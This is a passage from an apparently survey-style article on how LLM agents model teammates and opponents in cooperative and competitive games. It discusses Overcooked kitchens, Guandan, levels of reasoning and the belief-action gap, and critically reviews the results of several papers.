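The result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and scores start at 0. In the fragment, hypothesis A has been right three times, so its score rose to 0.30, 0.51 and then 0.66. Hypothesis B was wrong once and then right twice, so its score went to −0.30, 0.09 and then 0.36. A hypothesis counts as validated above 0.7, which takes at least four correct predictions. The agent then uses it to plan and stops writing new hypotheses. One wrong prediction after the first four correct ones cuts the score from 0.76 to 0.23, and the agent starts writing hypotheses again. To average 0.7 over a long game, a hypothesis has to be right 85% of the time.

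Until a hypothesis about the teammate scores above 0.7, the agent acts on the newest one. It reviews its hypotheses only after deliveries, so the team has to serve four more dishes before the agent can validate a new hypothesis.

Cross and colleagues present the method as an approximation to Bayesian inference, but the scores aren't probabilities. If hypotheses A and B both correctly predict that Sam will pick up a dish, both scores rise, whereas Bayes' rule would leave the odds between them unchanged. A hypothesis can therefore pass the threshold by making easy predictions that its rivals also get right.

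The cooking test uses a version of the Asymmetric Advantages layout, where the players do best if they specialize. The table shows average rewards over five games, with standard errors. All the agents use GPT-4 except PPO, which is a trained network. ReAct reasons briefly and picks its next few actions, PlanReAct writes a high-level plan first, and Reflexion reviews how its last actions turned out.

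| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | ReAct | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 628 ± 35 | 403 ± 70 | 293 ± 38 | 225 ± 60 | 244 ± 76 |
| Semi-skilled | 499 ± 78 | 456 ± 56 | 403 ± 65 | 254 ± 39 | 86 ± 29 |
| Never moves | 427 ± 43 | 293 ± 37 | 398 ± 34 | 384 ± 21 | 0 |

Hypothetical Minds has the highest average score with every partner, but its lead over the next-best agent is clear only with the skilled partner. With the semi-skilled partner, it leads PlanReAct by 43 points, well within the error bars. With the partner that never moves, it leads Reflexion by 29 points, which is also inconclusive. Hypotheses about a partner plausibly help most when the partner has a consistent strategy to adapt to.

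Cross and colleagues treat PlanReAct as a natural ablation of Hypothetical Minds, since it has the same planner without the hypotheses. In the cooking game, however, Hypothetical Minds also reviews failed actions, as Reflexion does, so that it won't keep trying to pick up a tomato while holding a dish. This review seems to matter, because Reflexion beat PlanReAct by 105 points without any hypotheses when the partner was motionless and there was very little to infer. Hypothetical Minds' 225-point lead over PlanReAct with the skilled partner may therefore come from both better partner modelling and fewer repeated mistakes. The comparison doesn't include an agent with the planner and the review of failed actions but no hypotheses, which would show how much each contributes.

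The paper's detailed ablations use a competitive game based on rock-paper-scissors, in which players collect coloured resources, then challenge each other. The largest improvement came from keeping at least one old hypothesis instead of relying only on the newest. Keeping more than three added little. Cross and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the agent having some memory of its past guesses, which is a form of record-keeping.

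Another version comes closer to separating the two explanations. It still keeps records, but its prompt no longer tells it to model the opponent, which removes most of the theory of mind. Instead, it writes strategies for its own play, scores them by the rewards they bring, and refines them. This version did very well against opponents that adapted but struggled against those that played the same move every time. Against one that always played rock, it wrote long, vague plans about staying unpredictable, although playing paper every time would have won. Describing the opponent seems to have helped the agent detect simple habits. This is evidence for modelling the other player, but it comes from an opponent in a different game, and a cook's habits may be harder to exploit.

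Newer agents have outscored Hypothetical Minds in cooking. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested language-model agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. An agent that computes a posterior over the teammate's current skill scored higher than Hypothetical Minds and every other language-model agent tested.

Newer models may also need less prompting to form a hypothesis. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows one model's written reasoning in round 14 of a game against an opponent that always cooperates. The model restated its instructions for ten sentences, then noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round. At that point, the measured probability that it had identified the opponent's strategy rose above chance. Removing that sentence changed the model's predictions for later sentences.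 This is a single example, but if it is typical, a separate list of hypotheses may help a newer model less than it helped GPT-4.

### Nested beliefs

A first-order belief is about what another player knows, wants or plans. A second-order belief is about what that player believes about someone else's mind, often the agent's. An invented prompt fragment with both might read:

> I know that the soup in pot 2 is ready. Sam does not know this, because Sam was at the counter when it finished. Sam probably thinks that I am still fetching onions and will not serve it.

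Yim, Chan and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt in Guandan, a Chinese card game for two teams of two (*Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, 2024). Each player starts with 27 cards and tries to get rid of them all. Partners can't talk or see each other's hands. A team wins 4 points if its members finish first and second, 2 if first and third, and 1 if first and last, and the other team loses the same amount. In these tests, both members of a team ran on the same language model.

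All versions of the agent receive the rules, the current scene and the history of play. The basic version makes a plan for each possible play and picks the most promising. The first-order prompt adds an instruction to infer the other players' cards and strategies from what they have played. The second-order prompt adds another to infer what those players are likely to believe about the agent's hand and its team's plan.

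In a sample decision, the teammate has just played a pair of nines, and the agent passes even though it holds a pair of aces that would beat them. Playing the aces would take the lead from a teammate who has fewer cards left and a better chance of finishing first. Passing is good teamwork, but it also follows from a fairly obvious rule of thumb against beating your own partner.

The same sample shows how errors in the record can undermine a belief. The scene description lists an opponent as the player of the nines, while the history correctly lists the teammate. In its second-order analysis, the model concludes that the next opponent has no pairs because that player didn't answer the teammate's pair of fours, but according to the history, the player answered with a pair of eights.

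A Guandan player sometimes has more than 80 legal plays, and the models mostly chose from the first five on the list. Yim and colleagues therefore added a tool that uses a program already trained to play Guandan to score every legal play, then gives the model the best five. The table shows average points per game against three kinds of opponent.

| Agent | Basic prompt | First-order prompt | Second-order prompt |
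|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without the tool | −2.13 | −1.59 | −1.59 |
| GPT-3.5 with the tool | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 with the tool | 1.26 | 1.39 | 2.17 |

For GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt, the tool added 2.8 points a game. First-order prompting added 0.5 without the tool and 0.3 with it. The language of the prompt mattered more than first-order prompting. With the tool and the basic prompt, the same agent scored −2.00 in English and 0.68 in Chinese, probably because most writing about Guandan is in Chinese. Some of the tool's benefit comes from shortening the list, but the tool also encodes knowledge of good play, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

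First-order prompting raised the average score for six of the seven language models. The improvements were mostly small, and the paper gives no error bars. Each average comes from 30 or 40 games against each kind of opponent, and scores can range from −4 to 4, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.3 could easily be chance.

GPT-4's gain from second-order prompting looks more reliable, but almost all of it comes from games against one opponent. Against Danzero+, the strongest trained program in the study, GPT-4's average loss shrank from 3.14 points with the first-order prompt to 0.88 with the second-order one. GPT-4 already beat the two weaker opponents so easily that it had little room to improve. None of the other six models gained more than 1 point against Danzero+ from the same change. The right number of levels may well depend on both the model and how the other players reason.

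It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from modelling the partner, because the prompts ask for beliefs about the teammate and both opponents together. A version that modelled only the teammate would separate the effect of modelling a partner from that of modelling opponents. A fairer test of record-keeping would give the basic agent a running count of unplayed cards. If the count helped as much as the first-order prompt, the benefit would have come from tracking cards, which a few lines of ordinary code could do.

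*BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) uses a simulator built in the video game Minecraft to represent most of the nested beliefs. The simulator keeps a separate copy of the world for each agent and updates it only with what that agent could see. An observer's copy can contain a copy for another agent, holding what the observer thinks that agent has seen, and so on to further levels. The program then converts any of these copies into text for a language model.

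In a version of a classic psychology test, Sally puts a diamond in the left chest and goes behind a wall, and Anne moves it to the right chest. The observer keeps one copy of the world for itself, with the diamond on the right, and another for Sally, with the diamond still on the left. To predict what Sally will do, GPT-4o receives her copy and the task of getting a diamond, and it opens the left chest. When the observer can see that Sally is watching Anne, GPT-4o opens the right chest. When Sally is watching but the observer can't see her, GPT-4o opens the left chest, which is the wrong prediction but a reasonable one given what the observer knows.

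A second test adds another level of belief. An ice cream seller who is moving from place A to place B tells John about the move, then tells Mary too, without John knowing. The program must say where John thinks Mary will go. Sagara and colleagues report that it chose B and call this correct. But if John doesn't know that Mary heard about the move, he should expect her to go to A, so either the paper contains a mistake or the program failed the test.

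BeliefNest models the partner largely by keeping a separate record for each person. The simulator works out what Sally knows, and the language model only has to read which chest holds the diamond. The task supplies Sally's goal, so the agent doesn't have to infer it. Giving GPT-4o a single log of who was where and who moved what, then asking the same questions, would show whether the separate records help. Sagara and colleagues don't report that comparison or a score for a team working together.

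## What happens when the partner is also modelling the agent?

A second-order prompt has an agent consider what the other players believe about it. This helps only if those players are modelling the agent in roughly the way the prompt assumes. Two agents that each try to anticipate the other can get in each other's way even when both understand the situation well.

### Levels of reasoning in a corridor

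Researchers describe this kind of reasoning in levels. A level-0 agent acts on what it sees without modelling its partner, which it treats as part of the surroundings. A level-1 agent assumes its partner is level 0, predicts what that partner will do, and chooses the best response. A level-2 agent assumes its partner is level 1, and so on.

Suppose two people meet in a corridor, both walking on the window side. If exactly one of them crosses to the other side, they pass. If both cross or both stay, they are still face to face and have to try again.

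A level-0 walker sees somebody in the way and crosses. A level-1 walker expects the other person to cross, so it stays. A level-2 walker expects the other person to stay, so it crosses.

| | Partner is level 0 (crosses) | Partner is level 1 (stays) | Partner is level 2 (crosses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (crosses) | Blocked | Pass | Blocked |
| Level 1 (stays) | Pass | Blocked | Pass |
| Level 2 (crosses) | Blocked | Pass | Blocked |

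A level-1 walker always gets past a level-0 partner, but if it reasons one step further, to level 2, the two always block each other. Deeper reasoning doesn't help in itself here, because with only two options the walkers pass whenever one's level is odd and the other's is even. A level-3 walker would therefore also get past a level-0 partner, despite being wrong about how that partner thinks.

This offers another explanation for an older result. In *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a project-manager agent predict what four engineer agents would do in a programming task. They tested five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B. The level-1 manager predicted the engineers better than the level-2 manager in 14 of 20 comparisons, and worse in four. Shao and colleagues suggested that the level-2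 manager was overthinking. But if the engineers weren't modelling the manager, the level-1 manager correctly assumed this, and the level-2 manager was working from a wrong description of them. Rerunning the programming task with engineers of different levels would help to decide between the two explanations, but nobody has done so.

### Matched and mismatched pairs

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the level of theory of mind in both the agent and its partner. They built agents of levels 0, 1 and 2 on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024. Before a level-1 agent acts, the program asks the model what a level-0 partner would do and adds the answer to the prompt. For a level-2 agent, the program first runs the same steps from the partner's side to predict what a level-1 partner would do.

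The simplest task turns the corridor into a points game. In each of 15 rounds, the agents choose A or B at the same time and get 5 points if their choices differ, for a maximum of 75. Depending on the version, an agent sees either its partner's last choice or how often the partner has made each choice. Every game starts just after a failed round, because pairs that succeed once tend to keep succeeding.

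In two grid games, each agent has to reach its own goal without colliding with the other. The second grid is so narrow that one agent must first move away from its goal to let the other through. The last task is to make onion soup in a symmetrical version of Cramped Room with a single pot. The table shows averages over 30 runs, combined here across the two starting roles. In the grid games and the kitchen, lower is better, and failed runs count as 30 or 100 steps.

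| Levels | Points, last choice seen | Points, counts seen | Steps, first grid | Steps, narrow grid | Steps, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched: 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Mismatched: 0 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 97 |
| Mismatched: 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
| Mismatched: 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| Matched: 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
| Matched: 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 50 |

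Two agents that chose by coin toss would make different choices in half the rounds and average 37.5 points. Every mismatched pair scored lower, so reasoning consistently about the partner was worse than choosing at random.

The results of the points game follow almost directly from the definitions of the levels, so they mostly confirm that Llama reasoned as instructed. The kitchen is a better test because it involves many more decisions, and matched pairs still finished in about half the time. But Mu and colleagues deliberately made the kitchen symmetrical and ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its choices nearly deterministic. The agents hardly ever showed the hesitation that usually lets two people who block each other in a corridor get past.

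A further test supports this reading. Mu and colleagues added an option C to the points game and raised the temperature to 0.9. When agents could see the last choice, mismatched pairs scored between 41 and 66 points and matched pairs between 47 and 74. Choosing at random would earn 50 in this version. Levels mattered less, but the test can't show whether the added option or the higher temperature was responsible.

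### An agent that estimates its partner's level

If the right level depends on the partner, an agent can try to estimate the partner's level. The adaptive agent, A-ToM, runs three "experts" that each predict the partner's next action, one assuming the partner is level 0, one level 1 and one level 2. The agent picks one prediction, chooses the action that goes best with it, and then checks all three predictions against what the partner did. In effect, it reasons one level above its estimate of the partner, so with a level-2 partner it behaves like a level-3 agent.

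Mu and colleagues tried two ways of picking the prediction. Follow-the-leader uses the expert with the fewest mistakes so far. The Hedge rule gives each expert a weight, which starts at 1 and changes after every action:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The learning rate η is 1, so each mistake cuts an expert's weight to 37% of what it was.

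Suppose the partner in the corridor crosses. The level-0 and level-2 experts predicted this, and the level-1 expert did not. The weights for levels 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 0.37 and 1, which normalize to 42%, 16% and 42%. If the partner crosses again at the next meeting, the percentages become 47%, 6% and 47%. The agent draws one expert at random with these probabilities. It doesn't average the predictions, because the average would fall between crossing and not crossing, and no action would go well with a partner who did that.

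With two options, this update is the same as Bayes' rule for a partner who acts as its level implies 73% of the time. When two experts make the same correct prediction, the odds between them don't change, which avoids a flaw in how Hypothetical Minds scores its hypotheses. For the same reason, the agent can't tell level 0 from level 2 in a corridor, but this does no harm there because the same response works for both.

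In one kitchen game, the weights first moved at step 5, when both agents wanted the square next to the pot. A level-0 partner moved there and collided with the adaptive agent, while a level-1 partner expected the adaptive agent to take the square and waited. At step 6, the adaptive agent gave way to the level-0 partner, but with the level-1 partner it went ahead and got ready to put its ingredient in the pot. Before step 5, partners at different levels had no reason to act differently, so the adaptive agent had nothing to learn from.

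| Partner | Points, last choice seen: leader / Hedge | Steps, narrow grid: leader / Hedge | Steps, kitchen: leader / Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 75 / 73 | 7 / 9 | 44 / 47 |
| Level 1 | 70 / 70 | 10 / 10 | 52 / 55 |
| Level 2 | 75 / 73 | 8 / 9 | 46 / 47 |
| Another adaptive agent | 0 / 68 | 27 / 9 | 51 / 51 |

With partners of a fixed level, both rules did nearly as well as a matched agent, and follow-the-leader was slightly the better of the two. It scored 70 points with a level-1 partner, which corresponds to losing one round, as one would expect if it first assumed the partner was level 0 and corrected itself after one mistake.

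Two follow-the-leader agents scored nothing in the points game. They start with the same assumption, make the same mistake and correct it in the same way at the same time, so they remain blocked. The Hedge agents get past this because they draw their experts at random and eventually draw different ones.

Mu and colleagues also tested the adaptive agent in the kitchen with two partners that contain no language model: a greedy planner from the Overcooked-AI software and an agent trained by PBT. The adaptive agent mostly classed both as level 0. Under follow-the-leader, the average weight on level 0 was 93% for the planner and 80% for the PBT agent. Under Hedge, it was 75% for the planner and 55% for the PBT agent. Most of the remaining weight went to level 2.

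They conclude that neither partner has a genuine theory of mind, but the weights aren't quite enough to establish that. The weights depend on which of the three experts predicted best, and a trained agent might have learned to take its partner into account in a way that none of them describes. Levels 0 and 2 also often imply the same action, and the Hedge agent placed 36% of its weight for the PBT partner on level 2.

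The adaptive agent's advantage also shrank when the different types of agent played with one another. Its follow-the-leader version needed 48.1 steps on average, its Hedge version 49.2 and the PBT agent 49.1. A lead of one step means little when single games vary by 10 to 18 steps. The language-model agents with a fixed level needed 56 to 65 steps, more than the greedy planner's 54, so in this kitchen an agent did worse by modelling its partner at the wrong depth than by planning for itself.

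### When there is no history to learn from

The adaptive agent needs several encounters with the same partner, but strangers may meet only once. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example in which two self-driving Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each kept yielding to the other. Yielding works well with human drivers who take the initiative, but it produces a deadlock between identical cars.

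Hayler and colleagues tested models on nine games, one of which, Narrow Tunnel, reproduces this problem. The agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and must swap places, but only one of them fits in the middle square at a time, and every turn lowers the score by one point. The models received a plain description of each game and were told to choose actions that would work with independently developed partners. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the nine games.

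The game Cat & Dog shows how beliefs about a partner's beliefs go wrong. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability p, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average, so it beats removing the wall only if p is above 0.75. Two strangers have no agreed code, so p is probably close to 0.5.

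In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "light on" to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "light on" naturally meant a dog. The models did worse when told that they were playing with a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It now turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to work out which animal it was.

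More capable models were not reliably better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, nearly always removed the wall, but a much larger Qwen model did far worse. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often with more reasoning effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. But it also led the agents to keep taking the safe option in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

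### Partners that wait for a lead

Cooks can get stuck in the same way when they have to agree on a recipe. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a kitchen with three salads on the menu. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of a divider, so neither cook can make one alone, and they can't talk. They have 40 time steps to deliver one salad, and they play five episodes in a row together.

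NestRL trains neural networks in levels. The level-0 cooks are scripts that make one recipe each and ignore their partner. The level-1 cooks train with these scripts, so they learn to work out which recipe the other cook is making. The level-2 cook trains with a set of level-1 cooks that no longer change.

The level-1 cooks learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their scripted partner in 85.5% of episodes. Two cooks that both wait make no progress, which was a problem for agents trained only with scripted partners. These agents succeeded about 95% of the time with scripted partners but only 35% to 63% of the time with unfamiliar level-1 cooks. The level-2 cook learned to go first, committing before its partner in 79.6% of episodes, and succeeded 82% of the time. When Biswas and colleagues trained five other kinds of network in the same way, the success rates of all five rose to between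 68% and 92%. In games with 25 people, the level-2 cook delivered 79.6% of salads, compared with 52.0% for PACE, a rival method trained only with scripted partners.

In a harder version with six recipes and 80 time steps, each level-1 cook can make only two of the recipes, and the level-2 cook isn't told which. The level-2 cook learned to probe by picking up an ingredient and holding it. A partner that can use that ingredient fetches a matching one after a median of 12 steps, while a partner that can't takes a median of 29 steps to pick up anything it can use. The level-2 cook almost always waited for its partner to handle a usable ingredient before putting its own on the plate.

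### ProAgent on GPT-6.1 Sol

Biswas and colleagues also tested ProAgent with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model from late 2026. ProAgent has the model write a guess about its teammate before choosing a skill. Very few tests have used this design with such a recent model.

The prompt shows the kitchen as a map made of text characters, with both cooks and all objects, and lists what each cook holds and what the agent can reach. This gives the model more information than the original ProAgent did, which told GPT-3.5 to ignore locations. The prompt also summarizes earlier episodes with the same partner, including what each cook picked up and when. The rest follows the original design, and the model can plan one or more skills at a time, such as chopping an ingredient or waiting for a set number of steps.

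Biswas and colleagues first tried having language models choose single moves, but the models often failed even at jobs that need no partner, such as fetching and chopping an ingredient. The researchers don't name the models or give scores for this version. These failures suggest that the skills and the path-finder are still essential, but they don't show how well the models understood their partners.

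The table compares success rates with unfamiliar level-1 cooks. ProAgent had no training in either kitchen.

| Agent | Partner can make every recipe: agent trained with scripts | Partner can make every recipe: agent trained with level-1 cooks | Partner can make two of six recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% | 38% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% | 32% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% | 41% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% | 28% |
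| LILI | 44% | 68% | 36% |
| NestRL | 63% | 82% | 77% |
| ProAgent with GPT-6.1 Sol | 89% (no training) | 89% (no training) | 33% |

In the last column, only NestRL had trained with level-1 cooks. The other networks had trained with scripts, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done with the same training.

ProAgent succeeded with the scripted partners in every episode of both versions. Each scripted partner makes only one recipe, so an agent that picked a recipe at random would usually have failed. This is good evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol can infer a partner's goal from its actions, though the inference is easy once the partner is carrying a tomato.

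ProAgent's 89% with level-1 cooks is weaker evidence that it infers its partner's goals, because those cooks follow whoever goes first. The scripts never model anyone, yet in episodes where a salad reached the plate, scripts and level-1 cooks delivered it about 88% of the time. ProAgent could have gotten a similar score by choosing a salad and sticking to it.

When partners could make only some of the recipes, the same approach failed. A partner that is waiting for the agent to act reveals very little, so the agent has to act and watch the response. ProAgent's 33% success rate is what an agent would get by picking a recipe at random and finishing it whenever the partner was able to help. Its success rate still rose from 16% to 46% over the five episodes with each partner, so it was learning something from the summaries.

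The agent could have learned much faster. The partners come in three types, and no two types share an ingredient. If capable partners always followed its lead, an agent could try a recipe for one type and rule that type out if the episode failed. It would succeed in a third of first episodes, two thirds of second episodes and every later episode. That averages 80%, slightly above NestRL's 77%, without training or any subtle reading of the partner's movements.

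Biswas and colleagues don't report how often ProAgent's written predictions were right, and they didn't test a version without them. The low score could therefore mean that GPT-6.1 Sol failed to infer what its partner could make, or that it inferred this correctly and still chose the wrong recipe. They also left ProAgent out of the games with people, so its 89% comes from play with trained networks that had learned to follow.

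## Why do agents that read a teammate correctly still do the wrong thing?

ProAgent's poor results with partners who could make only some of the recipes might mean that it misread them, or that it read them correctly and then chose the wrong task. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another player will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that player. Tests on people usually measure only prediction, because we assume that people who can predict what someone will do also use that knowledge. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this about language models.

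*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines applied theory of mind slightly differently. It counts predicting someone's behaviour as already applying knowledge of their mind, and treats identifying their beliefs as the more basic ability. The distinction comes partly from clinical psychology, which describes some people who can identify others' beliefs correctly but fail to use them when predicting social behaviour.

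### Predicting a player and responding to one

In the simplest test by Riemer and colleagues, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the points the best possible strategy would have earned minus the points the model earned. A player that always makes the winning move has a regret of 0 per round, and one that chooses at random averages 1.

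| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program, no language model | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent's move almost every time but played about as well as a random player. One prompt had the model complete a sentence about what the other player chose, and a separate prompt asked for its own choice. The model may not have predicted the opponent's move when choosing its own.

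Riemer and colleagues put a model's prediction of the other player's move into the prompt for its own move. Mixtral's regret was still 0.64, although playing the best reply to each prediction would have reduced it to 0.12. They then told Llama-3 70B what the other player was about to do. Its regret was 0.24, three times that of a simple learning program that had to work out the opponent's habit for itself. In a cooperative game where both players score only if they choose the same option, Llama-3 lost 1.34 points a round even with this information, compared with 0.21 for the program.

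Long prompts seem to be part of the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing either the history of play or the table of points from the prompt cut Llama-3's regret from 0.77 to between 0.2 and 0.25. The model already had the other player's move, so most of the removed text was a distraction.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. The DeepSeek model, from early 2025, reasons at length before it answers and showed the opposite pattern, playing almost perfectly but predicting badly. Presumably its reasoning about a move included a better prediction than the one it gave when asked separately. The prediction a model gives when asked is therefore an unreliable guide to the one it uses when it acts. The DeepSeek model was also inconsistent against opponents that responded to its moves, doing very well in the cooperative game but having a regret of 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors.

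### How general is the gap?

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in a simulated house where each agent knows different facts. It recorded whether the agents completed the task and afterwards asked them what their teammates knew. On the hard set of tasks, no model completed the same task in all three attempts. Gemini-Pro completed 7% of attempts but passed the questions about what its teammates knew in 63%.

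On the standard set, however, Gemini-Pro completed 39% of attempts and passed the belief questions in only 28%. The method used to generate the hard tasks may explain some of this reversal. A program wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and leading models had failed to complete 90% of the examples for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. Selecting for tasks that models fail to complete, without also selecting for wrong answers about beliefs, will tend to lower completion rates more than belief scores.

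A model can also fail to act on its own correct reasoning when it has no partner. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma2 27B had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, using a standard formula that gives extra weight to options it has rarely tried. Its written reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it had trouble choosing the option that scored highest in its own calculations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this "knowing-doing gap" and the gap between literal and functional theory of mind as the same problem.

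Sometimes the difficulty does lie in reading the other players. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) compared scenarios in which a model had to work out who knew what with versions that listed this information. The list greatly improved the stronger models' choices but didn't help the weakest ones. So the stronger models could act on knowledge about other players once it was stated explicitly. Models that reason before answering typically wrote out their own list.

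Reasoning also reduced the gap in a test with a single agent. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the open model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They define the belief-action gap as the value a model loses by not choosing the best action given its estimated beliefs. This loss averaged 0.47 when the model had to act immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. The measure is rough because the researchers had to estimate what the model valued from its choices. When the model reasoned first, their estimate predicted only 45% of its actions in unfamiliar states.

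The model typically settled on its choice about halfway through its reasoning. When the text stated a decision, the model had usually settled on its choice several hundred tokens earlier. A sentence such as "my teammate is getting a dish, so I will get an onion" may therefore describe a choice the model has already made.

### Deciding when to drop a skill

Kitchen agents can also fail because the program usually calls the language model only when a skill ends. An agent that has set off to wash a plate will therefore finish washing it, even if its teammate has just started the same job.

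*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, by Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, describes BayesBeliefAgent, which is designed to fix this problem. The agent uses ordinary code to track what its teammate is doing and decide when to interrupt its own current skill. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, then chooses a new skill.

The tracker assigns a probability to each skill the teammate might be carrying out. These are broad jobs, such as preparing rice, handling plates or serving. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

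posterior(skill) ∝ prior(skill) × P(action 1 | skill) × P(action 2 | skill) × …

To set the prior, the program counts how many times the teammate seems to have completed each skill earlier in the game, adds 1 to each count, and scales the results to add up to 1. It estimates the probability of each action by calculating how likely the agent's own movement controller would be to make the same move while carrying out the skill. This assumes that the teammate moves around the kitchen much as the agent would, so a teammate who takes strange routes could mislead the program.

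The program interrupts the agent only if all of these conditions hold:

- The teammate's recent actions have a combined probability below 0.04 under the skill the tracker considers most likely.
- That skill has been the most likely one for at least three updates.
- Its posterior probability is at least 0.65.
- The agent is partway through a skill of its own.
- A waiting period of six steps since the last interruption has passed.

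The program checks for a contradiction before it updates the posterior. If it updated first, the tracker might switch to a skill that explains the new action, leaving no conflict to detect.

### One interruption, step by step

The thresholds in this example come from the paper, but the kitchen events and their probabilities are invented. Suppose the tracker considers only three jobs: rice, plates and meat. Sam, the teammate, has completed four rice jobs, one plate job and no meat jobs. The prior probabilities are therefore 5/8 for rice, 2/8 for plates and 1/8 for meat.

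Sam takes three steps towards the rice. Each step has a probability of 0.8 if Sam is preparing rice and 0.4 if Sam is doing either of the other jobs. The weights are:

- rice: 0.625 × 0.8³ = 0.320
- plates: 0.250 × 0.4³ = 0.016
- meat: 0.125 × 0.4³ = 0.008

Dividing by their sum gives rice a posterior probability of 93%. Meanwhile, GPT-4o has selected washing plates as the agent's task, which is sensible while Sam makes rice.

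Sam then turns round and picks up a dirty plate. If the probability of this action under the rice job is 0.02, the four actions together have a probability of 0.8³ × 0.02, or about 0.01, which is below 0.04. Rice has been the most likely job for three updates, its probability is well above 0.65, the agent is still washing, and there has been no recent interruption. The program therefore stops the washing.

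If the new action has a probability of 0.8 under the plates job and 0.02 under the meat job, the tracker raises the probability of plates to 66% and lowers that of rice to 33%. GPT-4o receives these figures and can send the agent to make the rice.

If the tracker had assigned rice a probability of only 60% before Sam picked up the plate, the program would have updated the posterior, but the agent would have kept washing. The confidence threshold prevents needless interruptions, but it also means that some correct updates don't immediately change what the agent does.

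Another weakness of the contradiction formula is that multiplying many probabilities gives a small number even when none of the actions is surprising. Ten actions with a probability of 0.7 each have a combined probability of about 0.03, which is below the threshold. The agent interrupted itself only a few times in most games, so either such cases were rare or the program's calculation differs from the published formula.

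### Measuring the belief-action gap

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in a burrito version of Overcooked. The cooks chop and fry meat or mushrooms, boil rice, wash plates and combine the ingredients with a tortilla. A game lasts 2,400 steps. The three kitchens are called Open, Ring and Forced Coordination.

The 12 partners are networks trained to strongly favor or avoid certain tasks. These tasks are plating food and washing plates for Group 1, chopping and putting rice in the pot for Group 2, and fetching mushrooms and rice for Group 3. For example, during training some Group 1 partners earned 20 points each time they washed a plate and others lost 30.

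The main measure is the belief-action gap, the share of decisions in which the agent correctly identifies its partner's current skill but still picks or continues an action that does not fit that skill. The table compares BayesBeliefAgent with the agent that the researchers label ProAgent.

| Measure (BayesBeliefAgent / ProAgent) | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the partner's skill | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
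| Belief-action gap | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.47 |
| Chose a fitting skill within three steps of a contradiction | 0.66 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.26 |
| Both cooks on the same skill | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.41 |

In the Open kitchen, the agents were equally good at identifying what their partner was doing, but BayesBeliefAgent halved the gap. On its face, this is strong evidence that the agents differed in how they used what they had correctly inferred.

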